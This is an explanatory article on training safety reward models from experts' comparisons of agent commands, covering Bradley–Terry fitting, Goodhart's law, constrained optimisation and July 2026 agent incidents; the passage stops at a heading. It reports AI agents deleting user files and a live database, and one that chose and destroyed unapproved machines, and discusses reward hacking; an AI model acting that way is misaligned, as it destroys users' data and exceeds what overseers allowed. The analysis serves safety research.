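# Learning safety reward models from security experts' comparisons of agent actions, and the risks of optimising against them

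## Risky commands, preference comparisons and reward models

A safety reward model gives a numerical prediction of how safe people would judge an action to be. An agent, here, is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line. One proposal for making agents more careful is to build a safety reward model from security experts' judgements and then train agents to score well on it. No published study appears to have carried out the whole procedure with security experts judging sequences of commands, so the evidence comes from studies of parts of it and of similar procedures.

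The proposal addresses cases where a person asks an agent for something harmless and the agent picks a command that nobody can undo. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its coding models, gives the examples "Clean the folder" and "reset the branch". For the first request, an agent might run `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything inside it without asking for confirmation. For the second, it might run `git reset --hard`, which discards edits that the user has not yet saved to the project's history. Both commands also have routine uses, and banning `rm -rf` would block ordinary work such as deleting folders of temporary files. Whether the command is a mistake depends on facts that the request leaves out, such as whether a backup exists, or whether the files are leftovers from a build or the only copy of a week's work. Weighing such facts takes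 judgement, which the experts are meant to supply.

### The deletions of July 2026

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026, and within days users of the flagship, Sol, reported lost data. Matt Shumer, the founder of an AI startup, wrote that Sol had deleted almost all the files on a Mac. Three days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported the loss of a product's live database. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, Lemos had asked for seed data (made-up records) for testing on a local machine. The agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup step that emptied the table of users and any tables that depended on it. The project's setting for its test database pointed to the live one. The same command would have been harmless on a real test database, so an expert who saw only the command would have had little reason to object. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI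 GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, counted three developers with separate losses by 15 July.

OpenAI investigated a handful of reports and confirmed that the model had deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described the most common pattern in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). The user had given the agent full access to the machine, with no sandbox (an area isolated from the rest of the computer) and no automatic review of its commands. The agent tried to set up a temporary directory by changing HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, and then deleted the home directory by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the company described such deletions as extremely rare and promised extra safeguards. Anthropic's Claude made a similar error, wiping a developer's 700 GB home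 directory during a test of safeguards against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

OpenAI was already training its coding models not to overwrite users' work, and had tested how well they avoided it. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which evaluators plant a user's changes and data in the agent's workspace, and the agent has to finish its task without overwriting them. OpenAI reports that Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, against 0.88 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Both models scored 0.44 on a stricter measure that also requires the agent to complete the task correctly. The evaluators built the test to provoke overwriting, so the scores don't measure how often it happens in daily use.

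OpenAI took coding tasks from its own staff's use of agents, cut each record off at a fixed point, and had Sol and GPT-5.5 each continue from there while another model simulated the tools. A monitoring model then graded their actions on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Sol took actions of severity 3 more often than GPT-5.5. This level covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, and OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without approval. In one case from the company's internal use, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one). Sol could not find them under those names, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and a tendency to treat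 anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed.

The card describes the absolute rates as low. The longest bar in its chart is 0.00251, or about 1 task in 400, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, takes that bar to count cases of getting around restrictions, in which case it would not measure deletions. GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship, drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Even at half the rate, agents can still delete many files when many people run them all day.

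### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent's trajectory is the full record of its run. It contains the user's instructions, the model's reasoning, the commands it ran and the system's output after each one. The command sequence is only the ordered list of commands. The difference matters for judging safety. In the Lemos case, the command sequence looks like an ordinary test run and cleanup, but the trajectory might also contain the configuration file with the live database's address, if the agent had opened it.

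A policy is the agent's rule for choosing what to do next. A language model's policy assigns probabilities to possible next actions based on the trajectory so far, and training changes these probabilities. For example, a policy might put 70% on listing the contents of a folder, 25% on asking the user a question and 5% on deleting the folder straight away.

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times and receives a number, called the reward, for each attempt. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In programming, the reward often comes from automatic tests that check whether the finished code works. If only passing the tests earns reward, an agent that deletes the user's notes while producing a working program gets the same reward as one that leaves them alone, so training does not teach it to be careful.

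Adding a penalty for unsafe behaviour would help, but the earlier examples suggest that it would be hard to write a formula for what counts as unsafe. Developers can instead fit a reward model to human judgements. This is a second model, usually a neural network, that scores an action or a whole trajectory. A safety reward model is one fitted to judgements of safety.

### From comparisons to scores

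*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method, using simulated robots and Atari video games. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that came closer to what they wanted. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. With about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do a backflip. Writing a formula for a good backflip in terms of joint angles and speeds is laborious and easy to get wrong, but almost anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano and colleagues also tried asking people for scores, but comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and the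 reward model scored the rest.

To apply this procedure to the command line, researchers could show an expert a task, such as freeing up disk space, and two command sequences for it. One sequence lists the largest folders, checks which hold temporary files and deletes those. The other deletes every file that version control does not track. The expert would mark the first as safer. This comparison needs no numerical scale. With one, it would be hard to say whether the second sequence deserves a 3 or a 4 out of 10, and two experts might use the scale quite differently.

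To turn choices into scores, researchers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Call the two alternatives A and B, and their scores r(A) and r(B). The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. This function is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 2 points more than B, the model predicts that the judge will choose A about 88% of the time, since 1/(1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 1/1.135 ≈ 0.88.

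Training uses the formula to infer scores from the experts' recorded choices. The algorithm adjusts the reward model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 88% and the expert chose A, the penalty is about 0.13. If the expert chose B, the penalty is about 2.13, and the algorithm moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. Over thousands of comparisons, the reward model can learn features that correlate with the experts' choices, such as a check before a deletion, and it can then score sequences that no expert has seen.

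Two properties of the formula matter for safety. First, it uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and no particular score marks the point at which a command becomes acceptable. If both sequences in a pair destroy the user's data, the model still ranks one as safer. Second, the size of the gap between two scores reflects how predictably experts choose between the sequences, which can differ from how much is at stake. Nearly every expert might prefer a sequence with a tidy log message to the same sequence without one, and the model would learn a large gap for a trivial difference. If experts split evenly between two ways of migrating a live database, the gap could be near zero even though one of them would have led to disaster.

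### True reward, proxy reward and Goodhart's law

The true reward is what the experts actually want, roughly that the agent does the job without damage they would object to. The proxy reward is the learned score used in its place. The two differ because experts make mistakes and overlook things, and because their comparisons cover only a small part of what an agent might do, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. Modest errors may do little harm while people only use the score to rank trajectories much like those the experts judged. Errors matter more in reinforcement learning, which changes the policy towards whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because the score is wrong.

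In one version of their experiment with the video game Pong, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, so nobody corrected the reward model as the agent's play changed. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of good play, and the agent became very good at that part. A similar failure could happen on a command line. If experts tend to prefer sequences that begin with a backup, an agent could collect the reward by copying the files to the same disk that it is about to wipe.

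The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. It is most often quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In this field, training past the point where a rising proxy reward stops raising the true reward is usually called overoptimisation. Researchers have fitted empirical laws to how soon that point arrives.

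The standard measure of how far training has moved a policy from its starting point is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, developers divide each action's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy, take the logarithm, and average the results over the actions the trained policy chooses. If training has changed nothing, the divergence is zero. For example, a starting policy might ask before deleting in half of cases and delete at once in the rest. If the trained policy always asks, the divergence for that choice is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. It would be the same if the trained policy always deleted at once, so the divergence doesn't show whether the change was for the better. Developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward during training to discourage large departures from the starting policy.

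There are three main views on what a developer should do with a safety score learned from experts' comparisons. The first is to include it in the reward used to train agents. The second is to treat safety as a separate limit, with a learned risk score that must stay below a set level however well the agent does its task. The third is to keep the learned score out of training and rely on other safeguards, such as sandboxes, explicit rules and monitors that watch the agent's actions.

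## The case for training agents on experts' comparisons

A system administrator who compares two plans for clearing a full disk can often say within a minute which is safer, but writing a rule that gives the right answer on every server is much harder. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, start from the same observation about fast-jet pilots, who recognise good flying but can't always explain it. They add in a footnote that real expertise is partly explicit, so practical systems would probably benefit from some hand-coded knowledge. That caveat matters more in security than in flying, because security teams already write a lot down. If company policy is to keep logs for 90 days, a hand-coded rule can enforce it. The learned score is for questions that the policy leaves open, such as whether a quick look at a folder was enough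 before emptying it.

A learned score can also cover commands that nobody thought to put on a list. A filter that blocks `rm -rf` still lets an agent delete log files with `find /var/log -type f -delete` or a short Python script. An expert would object to all three methods for the same reason, and with enough examples, a reward model may learn to penalise the deletion itself rather than particular commands.

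Experts can also object to a risky action that happened to do no harm. Suppose an agent empties a folder without checking its contents in 5% of its runs, and the files turn out to matter in one of every twenty such cases. Penalising only actual damage would correct the agent in 0.25% of runs, while penalising every unchecked deletion would correct it in 5%, twenty times as often.

Experts' comparisons of runs can give an agent something to learn from when separate ratings of each run would not. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using agents with an algorithm that collects several attempts at a task and rewards each one relative to the group's average. If a judge can only answer "appropriate" or "inappropriate" and gives every attempt the same answer, none is above average and the agent learns nothing from the group. Comparing the attempts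 in pairs can still rank them. In their tests, rewards from comparisons did better than rewards from such labels on most safety measures, although the judge was a language model, not an expert.

As of December 2026, no published study has had security experts compare command sequences, so the evidence for this view comes from video games, robots, simulated jets, phone assistants and chatbots.

### Collecting the comparisons

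Take an agent whose task is to free up space on a full server. Log files fill most of the disk, and the company keeps logs for 90 days. The agent might come up with any of these plans:

- **Plan A** runs `rm -rf /var/log/*` and deletes all the logs.
- **Plan B** lists the files, compresses the older ones and deletes only those past 90 days.
- **Plan C** lists the files and asks the user which ones can go.

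To collect comparisons, developers first choose a range of tasks and, for each task, several states of the machine. One copy of the server might have a nightly backup and another none. On a third, the log directory might really be a shared disk that other machines use. The outcome of the Lemos deletion depended on this kind of detail. If experts see the same commands in different states, the reward model has to use the state to predict their answers.

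The developers then have the agent attempt each task many times. A well-trained agent will rarely choose plan A, so most pairs would compare two careful plans. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which presents a test set for reward models that judge tool-using agents, gets more variety by rerunning each task with different underlying models, instructions and random seeds. About 70% of its runs came directly from these reruns, 22% are altered versions of runs, and 8% contain errors inserted by rule.

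Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, searched for dangerous behaviour more deliberately. Their method, ReQueST, learns a simulator from recordings of random behaviour and generates runs inside it for a person to label. It looks for runs on which several copies of the reward model predict different rewards, and for runs unlike anything labelled so far. It also looks for runs with the lowest predicted reward, to supply examples of unsafe behaviour, and the highest, to catch bad behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores as good. The reward model can therefore learn about dangerous behaviour without the agent trying it in the real environment.

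In a simple navigation task, ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent that used it never entered one. Models built with earlier methods recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues used simulated users, who labelled each step as good, unsafe or neutral and made no comparisons, but the idea would carry over quite naturally to a server. A language model could write the command sequences that the current reward model scores highest, and experts could check whether those scores are right.

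Each plan runs in a sandbox, which developers reset to the same starting state before running the next plan. For command-line work, the sandbox can be a real copy of the machine, an advantage over learned simulators, which sometimes show impossible outcomes. But the copy leaves out the systems the machine connects to, such as a payment service or a customer database, where some of the worst accidents happen.

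The expert then sees the task, both sets of commands, their output and a list of what changed on the disk. Showing the effects helps because few people can tell from a long script exactly which files it will remove. But an expert who knows that a deletion went badly may, in hindsight, blame the agent for missing something it could not have known. *SafeBranch* (2026), a study of agents that act in simulated physical environments, has a useful test for this, which accepts a pair only if the information available when the agent had to act justifies the safer action. That action must also be possible from the restored state, keep the task moving and fix the safety problem.

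Developers also have to decide which pairs are worth an expert's time. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) starts from 3,888 runs that automated evaluators scored from 0 (likely severe risk) to 3 (almost no risk). For safety training, it pairs two runs only if their scores differ by at least 2. This threshold gives cleaner labels but drops the close comparisons, which are the main reason to hire experts.

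The amount of expert time needed could vary enormously. For *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) gathered over 1.1 million comparisons of possible robot paths from eight people, who only had to glance at two lines drawn on a photograph. If a security expert needed five minutes to compare each pair of command sequences, that many comparisons would take more than 90,000 hours, while 500 would take about 42 hours.

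### Fitting the score

The disk-space example is small enough to fit by hand. Describe each plan by three features, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if false: whether it destroys logs that the company still has to keep, whether it looks at the files first, and whether it asks before changing anything. The safety score is a weighted sum of the features:

r = w₁ × destroys + w₂ × looks + w₃ × asks

Suppose an expert judges plan B safer than plan A, and plan C safer than plan B. All the weights start at zero, so every plan scores zero and the Bradley–Terry formula gives each of the expert's choices a probability of 50%. The penalty for each comparison is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so the total is 1.39.

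Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that reduces this penalty fastest. For each comparison, it takes the winner's features minus the loser's and multiplies them by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the expert's choice. The more the choice surprised the model, the larger the change. B minus A is (−1, 1, 0), because B avoids the destruction and looks first. C minus B is (0, 0, 1), because C differs only in asking. With a step size of 1, the new weights are

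w = 0.5 × (−1, 1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5)

| Plan | Destroys | Looks | Asks | Score before | Score after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete all logs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B: compress, delete expired logs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C: list files and ask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The model now gives a 73% probability to the expert's choice of B over A and 62% to the choice of C over B. The total penalty has fallen to about 0.79. Further steps would keep widening the gaps, because the two answers are consistent and wider gaps always lower the penalty. Developers usually stop training early or add a penalty for large weights.

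The fitted score has a flaw that an expert would spot at once. B differs from A both in looking first and in sparing the logs, and the model gives both differences equal credit. A plan that looks through the files and then destroys them all scores −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. A plan that deletes only expired logs, without listing them first, also scores 0. The model therefore rates the two plans as equally safe, although the first destroys records that the company needs.

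One more comparison can fix this. If the expert picks the plan that deletes only expired logs, the difference in features is (−1, −1, 0). A step on that comparison alone changes the weights to (−1, 0, 0.5), so only destruction now lowers the score. A, B and C now score −1, 0 and 0.5. A few pairs that separate two explanations can therefore be more useful than many that don't. This is also why ReQueST looks for runs that its reward models score differently.

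In a real reward model, a language model reads the task and the trajectory, and an extra output layer turns its internal representation into a single number. The penalty and the training procedure are the same, but the features are hidden in that representation rather than written out by hand, so a mistake like the one above is much harder to see.

### Asking experts for their reasons

An expert could also say why B is safer than A. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) includes such reasons in the labels. Its method, DROPJ, uses a car-racing video game in which driving onto the grass counts as unsafe. A person drives for about five minutes inside a learned simulator, sometimes going off the road on purpose, and then compares pairs of short clips from those drives.

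For each pair of clips, the person says whether each clip is safe and, only if both are, which one is better. If only one is safe, it gets a label of 1. If both are safe, the better one gets 0.75. Ties get 0.5. The yes-or-no answers show whether each clip is acceptable at all, which a comparison alone can't do. But the fitting step loses some of this information, because two unsafe clips get the same 0.5 as two equally good ones.

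Suppose the expert prefers B to A because A destroys logs, a safety reason labelled 1, and prefers C to B only because it is polite to ask, a reason labelled 0.75. The size of each adjustment is the label minus the predicted probability. With zero weights the model predicts 0.5 for both comparisons, so the first adjustment is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the safety reason and 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 for the other. As training continues, it stops widening the gap in scores for the 0.75 label once the model predicts 75%, at a gap of about 1.1, but keeps widening the gap for the label of 1. The size of the gap can therefore reflect what is at stake, which plain comparisons leave out.

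Kazantzidis and colleagues present the effect as a theorem, but their argument only concerns how strongly the labels influence the model when it is uncertain. The experiments are more persuasive. After 500 comparisons, which took about an hour, the car trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences (p = 0.0036) or on preferences that allowed ties (p = 0.02). It slowed down for corners and covered less track than the car trained on preferences that allowed ties. Giving reasons added less than a second to each answer.

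Relative to labelling single moments as good, unsafe or neutral, plain comparisons produced much better driving for the same amount of the person's time, but had no obvious effect on safety. This is an important qualification to the case for comparisons, because comparing clips taught the system what good driving looked like overall, while the reasons made it keep off the grass.

In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, the researchers gave each kind of danger its own weight. A slightly higher weight for grass than for potholes kept the car on the road but made it hit more potholes. Lowering the weight on collisions also made the car hit more potholes, because other cars knocked it into them. Security experts might similarly rank data loss above a service outage, and a low weight on one could lead to the other. For example, a full disk can stop a database from saving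 new records.

The method depended heavily on correct answers about pairs with unsafe driving. It coped when the researchers corrupted up to 10% of those answers, but broke down beyond 15%. When they corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the car still kept off the grass. A second labeller contradicted the first on only about 2% of the pairs with unsafe driving, but it is far easier to see whether a car is on the grass than whether a command is risky.

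### Whole runs or single steps

An expert who compares two runs of ten commands each doesn't say which command determined their preference, so the reward model has to infer this. Usually, the model gives each step a reward and scores the run by adding them up. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, first divide each run's score equally among its steps, then average these shares over all steps of the same kind.

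Suppose one run has nine harmless commands that only look at files, followed by a destructive deletion, and its score is −5. Another has ten commands that only look at files, and its score is +5. Dividing each score evenly among the steps gives −0.5 per step in the first run and +0.5 in the second. The only deletion gets −0.5, while the nineteen looking commands average (9 × −0.5 + 10 × 0.5) / 19, or about 0.03. The deletion therefore scores lower than looking, even though nobody marked it as the harmful step. If every run in the data that looked at files also destroyed them, looking would get the same −0.5.

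Experts can instead compare single steps from the same starting point. *SafeBranch* does this by winding an agent back to the moment before a safety violation and recording a safer way to continue. Its two safety checks fired 853 times across 608 runs and produced 753 pairs. Both halves of a pair are identical up to the decision, so the label clearly refers to that decision. However, comparing single steps can miss a dangerous plan in which every step looks reasonable. An agent might widen the permissions on a folder so that a test will pass, and ten commands later copy a password file into it. Only someone who sees the whole run would notice the danger.

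Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMobile*, keep whole runs but give more weight to the steps that matter most. They work with agents that operate phones, where the key actions are ones like confirming a setting or submitting an account form. Their score for a run is

score = Σ wₜ × log π(aₜ)

where π(aₜ) is the probability that the model gives to the action at step t, based on the screen and the earlier actions. An ordinary step has a weight of 1, and a key action has a larger one, especially if it is unsafe. Training raises the scores of safe runs above those of unsafe ones. If a deletion had a weight of 3, training would push three times as hard on its probability as on that of an ordinary command, so the nine harmless steps around it could not drown it out.

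SafeMobile changes the model's probabilities directly, without a separate reward model. The trained model then checks another agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. With the whole system in place, the success rate of attacks meant to trick the agent fell by 78.4%, and the rate of completed tasks changed by at most 5.6%. These figures don't isolate the effect of the weights. GPT-4o also wrote the unsafe runs, while the safe ones came from an existing dataset, so the model may have learned partly to tell the two sources apart.

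Security experts could mark the key command themselves with one more click. It wouldn't always be the obvious one. In the Lemos case, the cleanup step emptied the table, but the mistake was running the tests against the live database.

### Testing the reward model

Before using the score in training, developers should test it on tasks they did not use to fit it. Holding back random comparisons is not enough, because the training data may contain nearly the same pair from the same server. They should also test the score against the answers of experts who labelled none of the training data, since experts may disagree and the model could have learned only one person's habits.

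Seneviratne and colleagues' reward model picked the path that people preferred in 87.66% of validation comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. A model this accurate can still have learned the wrong lesson. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that their car could cope with a change in the colour of either the road or the grass, but drove much worse when both changed. The reward model had probably learned that grey is safe and green is not. A model trained on Linux commands could fail in the same way on a Windows server, which limits the claim that a learned score can judge commands that no list includes.

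Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better agent either. Bewley and colleagues compared neural networks with reward trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no tests that end in a reward. The trees predicted preferences more accurately than the networks on two of three flying tasks, but agents trained with the networks flew slightly better on all three. On a scale where 0 matches an agent trained on the true reward and 1 matches random flying, the trees' median results were 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05, and the networks' were all close to zero.

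In return, people can read the trees. Each had about 20 end points, few enough for an expert to check them all. In the task of chasing another aircraft, the learned tree rated flying below a safe altitude as very bad, and the agent broke that limit in only 8 of 500 flights. A tree for the disk-space task might first test whether a command deletes anything and then whether the agent had listed the files. An expert reading it would see straight away that listing the files doesn't establish whether anyone needs them.

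In the jet experiments, a formula chose between the flights, not a pilot. The results therefore show that the method can recover a known reward from about a thousand comparisons, but not that it can capture a pilot's judgement. Bewley and Lecue did use some human feedback, on standard benchmark tasks. The trees also relied on 30 measurements, such as altitude and roll, which engineers chose in advance. Nobody has an equivalent list for shell commands, and whether a command deletes something important can't be measured directly the way altitude can.

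### Training the agent

The agent's reward combines the pieces:

reward = task reward + λ × safety score − β × KL divergence

Here λ sets how much safety counts, and β sets how strongly moving away from the starting policy is penalised. We leave out the last term for now and set the task reward to 1 if the run frees up the disk and 0 if not. Without a safety score, A and B both get 1 and C gets 0, so training doesn't favour B over A. With λ = 1 and the fitted scores of −1, 0 and 0.5, A gets 0, B gets 1 and C gets 0.5. B is above the average of 0.5 and A is below it, so training makes B more likely and A less likely.

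The result depends on λ. At λ = 3, C earns 1.5 and B still earns 1, so the agent does best by always asking. The best plan changes at λ = 2, and the experts' answers can't be used to decide whether λ should be above or below that value, because the experts compared the plans only for safety.

A reward model makes it practical to train agents on experts' comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues had their AI judge compare every pair in each group of four runs, which takes six comparisons per group throughout training. No team of experts could keep up with that, but a fitted model can score each new run in a moment. Their results suggest that agents can learn from comparisons of whole runs. One model's harm score on a test of malicious requests fell from 0.18 to 0.09. Another model, Phi-4, was already very cautious before training. Afterwards it completed more harmless tasks but was somewhat less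 safe.

Seneviratne and colleagues come closest to the full procedure with human judges. People chose the safer or more appropriate of two paths for a robot. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to these choices, then trained navigation models on its score, with a penalty for straying from the original model's paths. They trained a second version to copy the path that people liked best. Compared with models that imitated the original recordings, the reward-trained version cut collisions and human interventions on a real four-legged robot by 80.1%, and the copying version cut them by 46.4%. Part of the gain may come from using every comparison, whereas copying uses only the preferred path. The researchers left out pairs that people marked as "both bad", and they don't describe the eight labellers as experts.

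Meta has used a safety reward model built on expert labels to train a large chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model on pairs of replies that expert annotators had compared for safety violations. When training the chatbot, they gave the safety reward a weight of 0.3 and helpfulness a weight of 0.7. They then added a third reward, which predicted whether users would react to a reply with a heart. The safety score fell with this reward weighted at either 0.1 or 0.3. The work shows that such a safety reward can be used at industrial scale and that another reward can counteract it. Because every version of the chatbot was trained with the safety reward at the same weight, the results give little evidence of how much effect it had. The reward model also scored chat replies, not agent actions.

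The closest work in security uses safety scores after training. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, study agents that defend a simulated network against an attacker. For each possible action, a model predicts how well it would protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of key servers. The scores are based on a formula for the damage prevented, not on experts' comparisons. While the agent is running, the system mixes its trained policy with a second policy that favours high-scoring actions. If the two are weighted equally, an action with a probability of 10% under the trained policy and 90% under the second has a probability of 50% in the mix. The approach worked on networks of 16 to 61 machines. When the researchers put the same objectives into the training reward instead, the method collapsed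 on the larger networks. This result comes from one simulator, but it is evidence against the assumption that a good safety score belongs in the training reward.

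## The case for treating safety as a separate limit

If a developer adds a safety score to the task reward, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh the penalty for a dangerous action. In the disk-space example, every plan that freed space earned the same task reward. Suppose the developer instead gives 1 point for every 10 GB freed. Plan A, which deletes all the logs, frees 70 GB and earns 7. Plan B, which deletes only the expired logs, frees 20 GB and earns 2. Plan C, which asks the user first, frees nothing for now and earns 0. The safety scores are still −1, 0 and 0.5, and λ is the weight on safety.

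| Plan | Task reward | Safety score | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 4.5 | Total at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete all logs | 7 | −1 | 6 | 2.5 | 1 |
| B: compress, delete expired logs | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C: list files and ask | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3 |

Plan B never scores highest, because plan A beats it at any λ below 5 and plan C beats it at any λ above 4. No choice of λ therefore produces an agent that cleans up carefully, though most administrators would pick B at once. They would rule out any plan that destroys records the company has to keep, then choose whichever remaining plan frees the most space.

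Researchers who favour a separate limit want training to work the same way. Mathematicians call this kind of problem constrained optimisation.

### Where zero should be

A limit needs a point on the scale where acceptable behaviour ends, but scores fitted to comparisons alone have no natural zero. A rule that blocks any plan scoring below 0 would stop plan A, which scores −1, but adding 100 to every score would let all three plans through. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because they only rank plans against each other.

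*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) solved this by having annotators judge harm separately from helpfulness when training a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For each pair of replies, annotators chose the more helpful one and, separately, the more harmful one. They also marked each reply as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness judgements were used to train an ordinary reward model, and the harm judgements to train a cost model, whose scores go up as replies get more harmful.

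Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also made the annotators more consistent. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference.

For a single pair, the cost model's training penalty is

loss = −log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s(w) × C(w)) − log σ(s(l) × C(l))

Here w is the more harmful reply, l is the less harmful one, C is the cost and σ is the logistic function. The label s is +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual penalty for a comparison. The other two work like comparisons with an imaginary reply that lies on the boundary and costs 0, so an unsafe reply should cost more than 0 and a safe reply less.

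Suppose an expert labels plan A unsafe and plan B safe, and judges A more harmful. If both start at a cost of 0, each of the loss's three terms is 0.69, for a total of 2.08. One step of gradient descent, applied directly to the two costs with a step size of 1, moves A to +1 and B to −1 and reduces the loss to 0.75. The safety labels fix the zero point. Adding 10 to both costs would leave the comparison term unchanged, but it would give B a cost of 9 despite its safe label and raise the loss to about 9.1.

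*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger dataset of this kind, with safety labels for 265,000 replies to 44,600 prompts, covering 19 categories of harm, and 166,800 preference comparisons. Twenty-eight crowdworkers labelled the data jointly with AI. When people later graded the safety of replies, the cost model's zero fell between the unsafe grades and the one safe grade. This is good evidence that a learned cost can have a meaningful zero, at least for chat replies.

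The dataset also grades unsafe replies by severity. Minor harm is brief, and a person can recover from it without outside help, while severe harm is widespread and lasting. A similar scale would suit agents, since losing a customer database is much worse than losing a cache. But the cost model's labels only distinguish safe from unsafe, so they don't capture that difference. Ji and colleagues also say that high-risk fields such as law, medicine and finance need experts to refine the labels, and system administration presumably does too.

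### Adjusting the weight during training

Ideally, every reply would cost at most zero. Reinforcement learning has no easy way to guarantee this for all possible replies, so Dai and colleagues put the limit on the average:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

E[R] and E[C] are the average reward and cost of the policy's replies, and d is a margin. If d is 3, the average cost has to be −3 or lower. To solve the problem, they used a Lagrangian, a standard way to turn a limit into a penalty:

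minimise over policies, maximise over λ ≥ 0: −E[R] + λ × (E[C] + d)

If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and a larger λ makes the violation more expensive. If the policy keeps to the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so there is no reason to raise λ. In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It trains the policy for a while on R − λC, then changes the weight:

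ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (E[C] + d)

In the first round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.01 and d was 0. Suppose the average cost is 10. Then ln λ rises from 0 to 0.01 × 1 × 10 = 0.1, and λ becomes 1.105. Suppose the heavier penalty then makes the policy more careful, and the average cost drops to −4. Now ln λ is 0.1 + 0.01 × 1.105 × (−4) ≈ 0.056, so λ falls to about 1.057. The developer no longer has to guess the weight but still has to choose the limit. The limit is probably easier to discuss with a security team than the weight, because zero is the boundary that the experts set themselves.

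Dai and colleagues trained a small model, Alpaca-7B, in three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its replies to the test prompts harmful before training and 2.45% afterwards, and also found the final model more helpful. Using GPT-4 as the judge, the researchers then compared their method, which adjusts the weight between the two goals, with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable weight.

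The drop to 2.45% is impressive, but it can't be attributed to the limit alone. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful replies, and added them to the training data. The results also come from single replies to single questions, where a refusal is nearly always safe. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had carried on.

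Later results support separate judgements, though less strongly. Ji and colleagues trained two versions of each of three models, one with separate judgements and a limit, the other with a single overall judgement and no limit. On harmlessness, the first version beat the starting model in 86.5%, 94.0% and 92.5% of comparisons, and the second did so in 86.1%, 88.6% and 86.8%.

### What an average can hide

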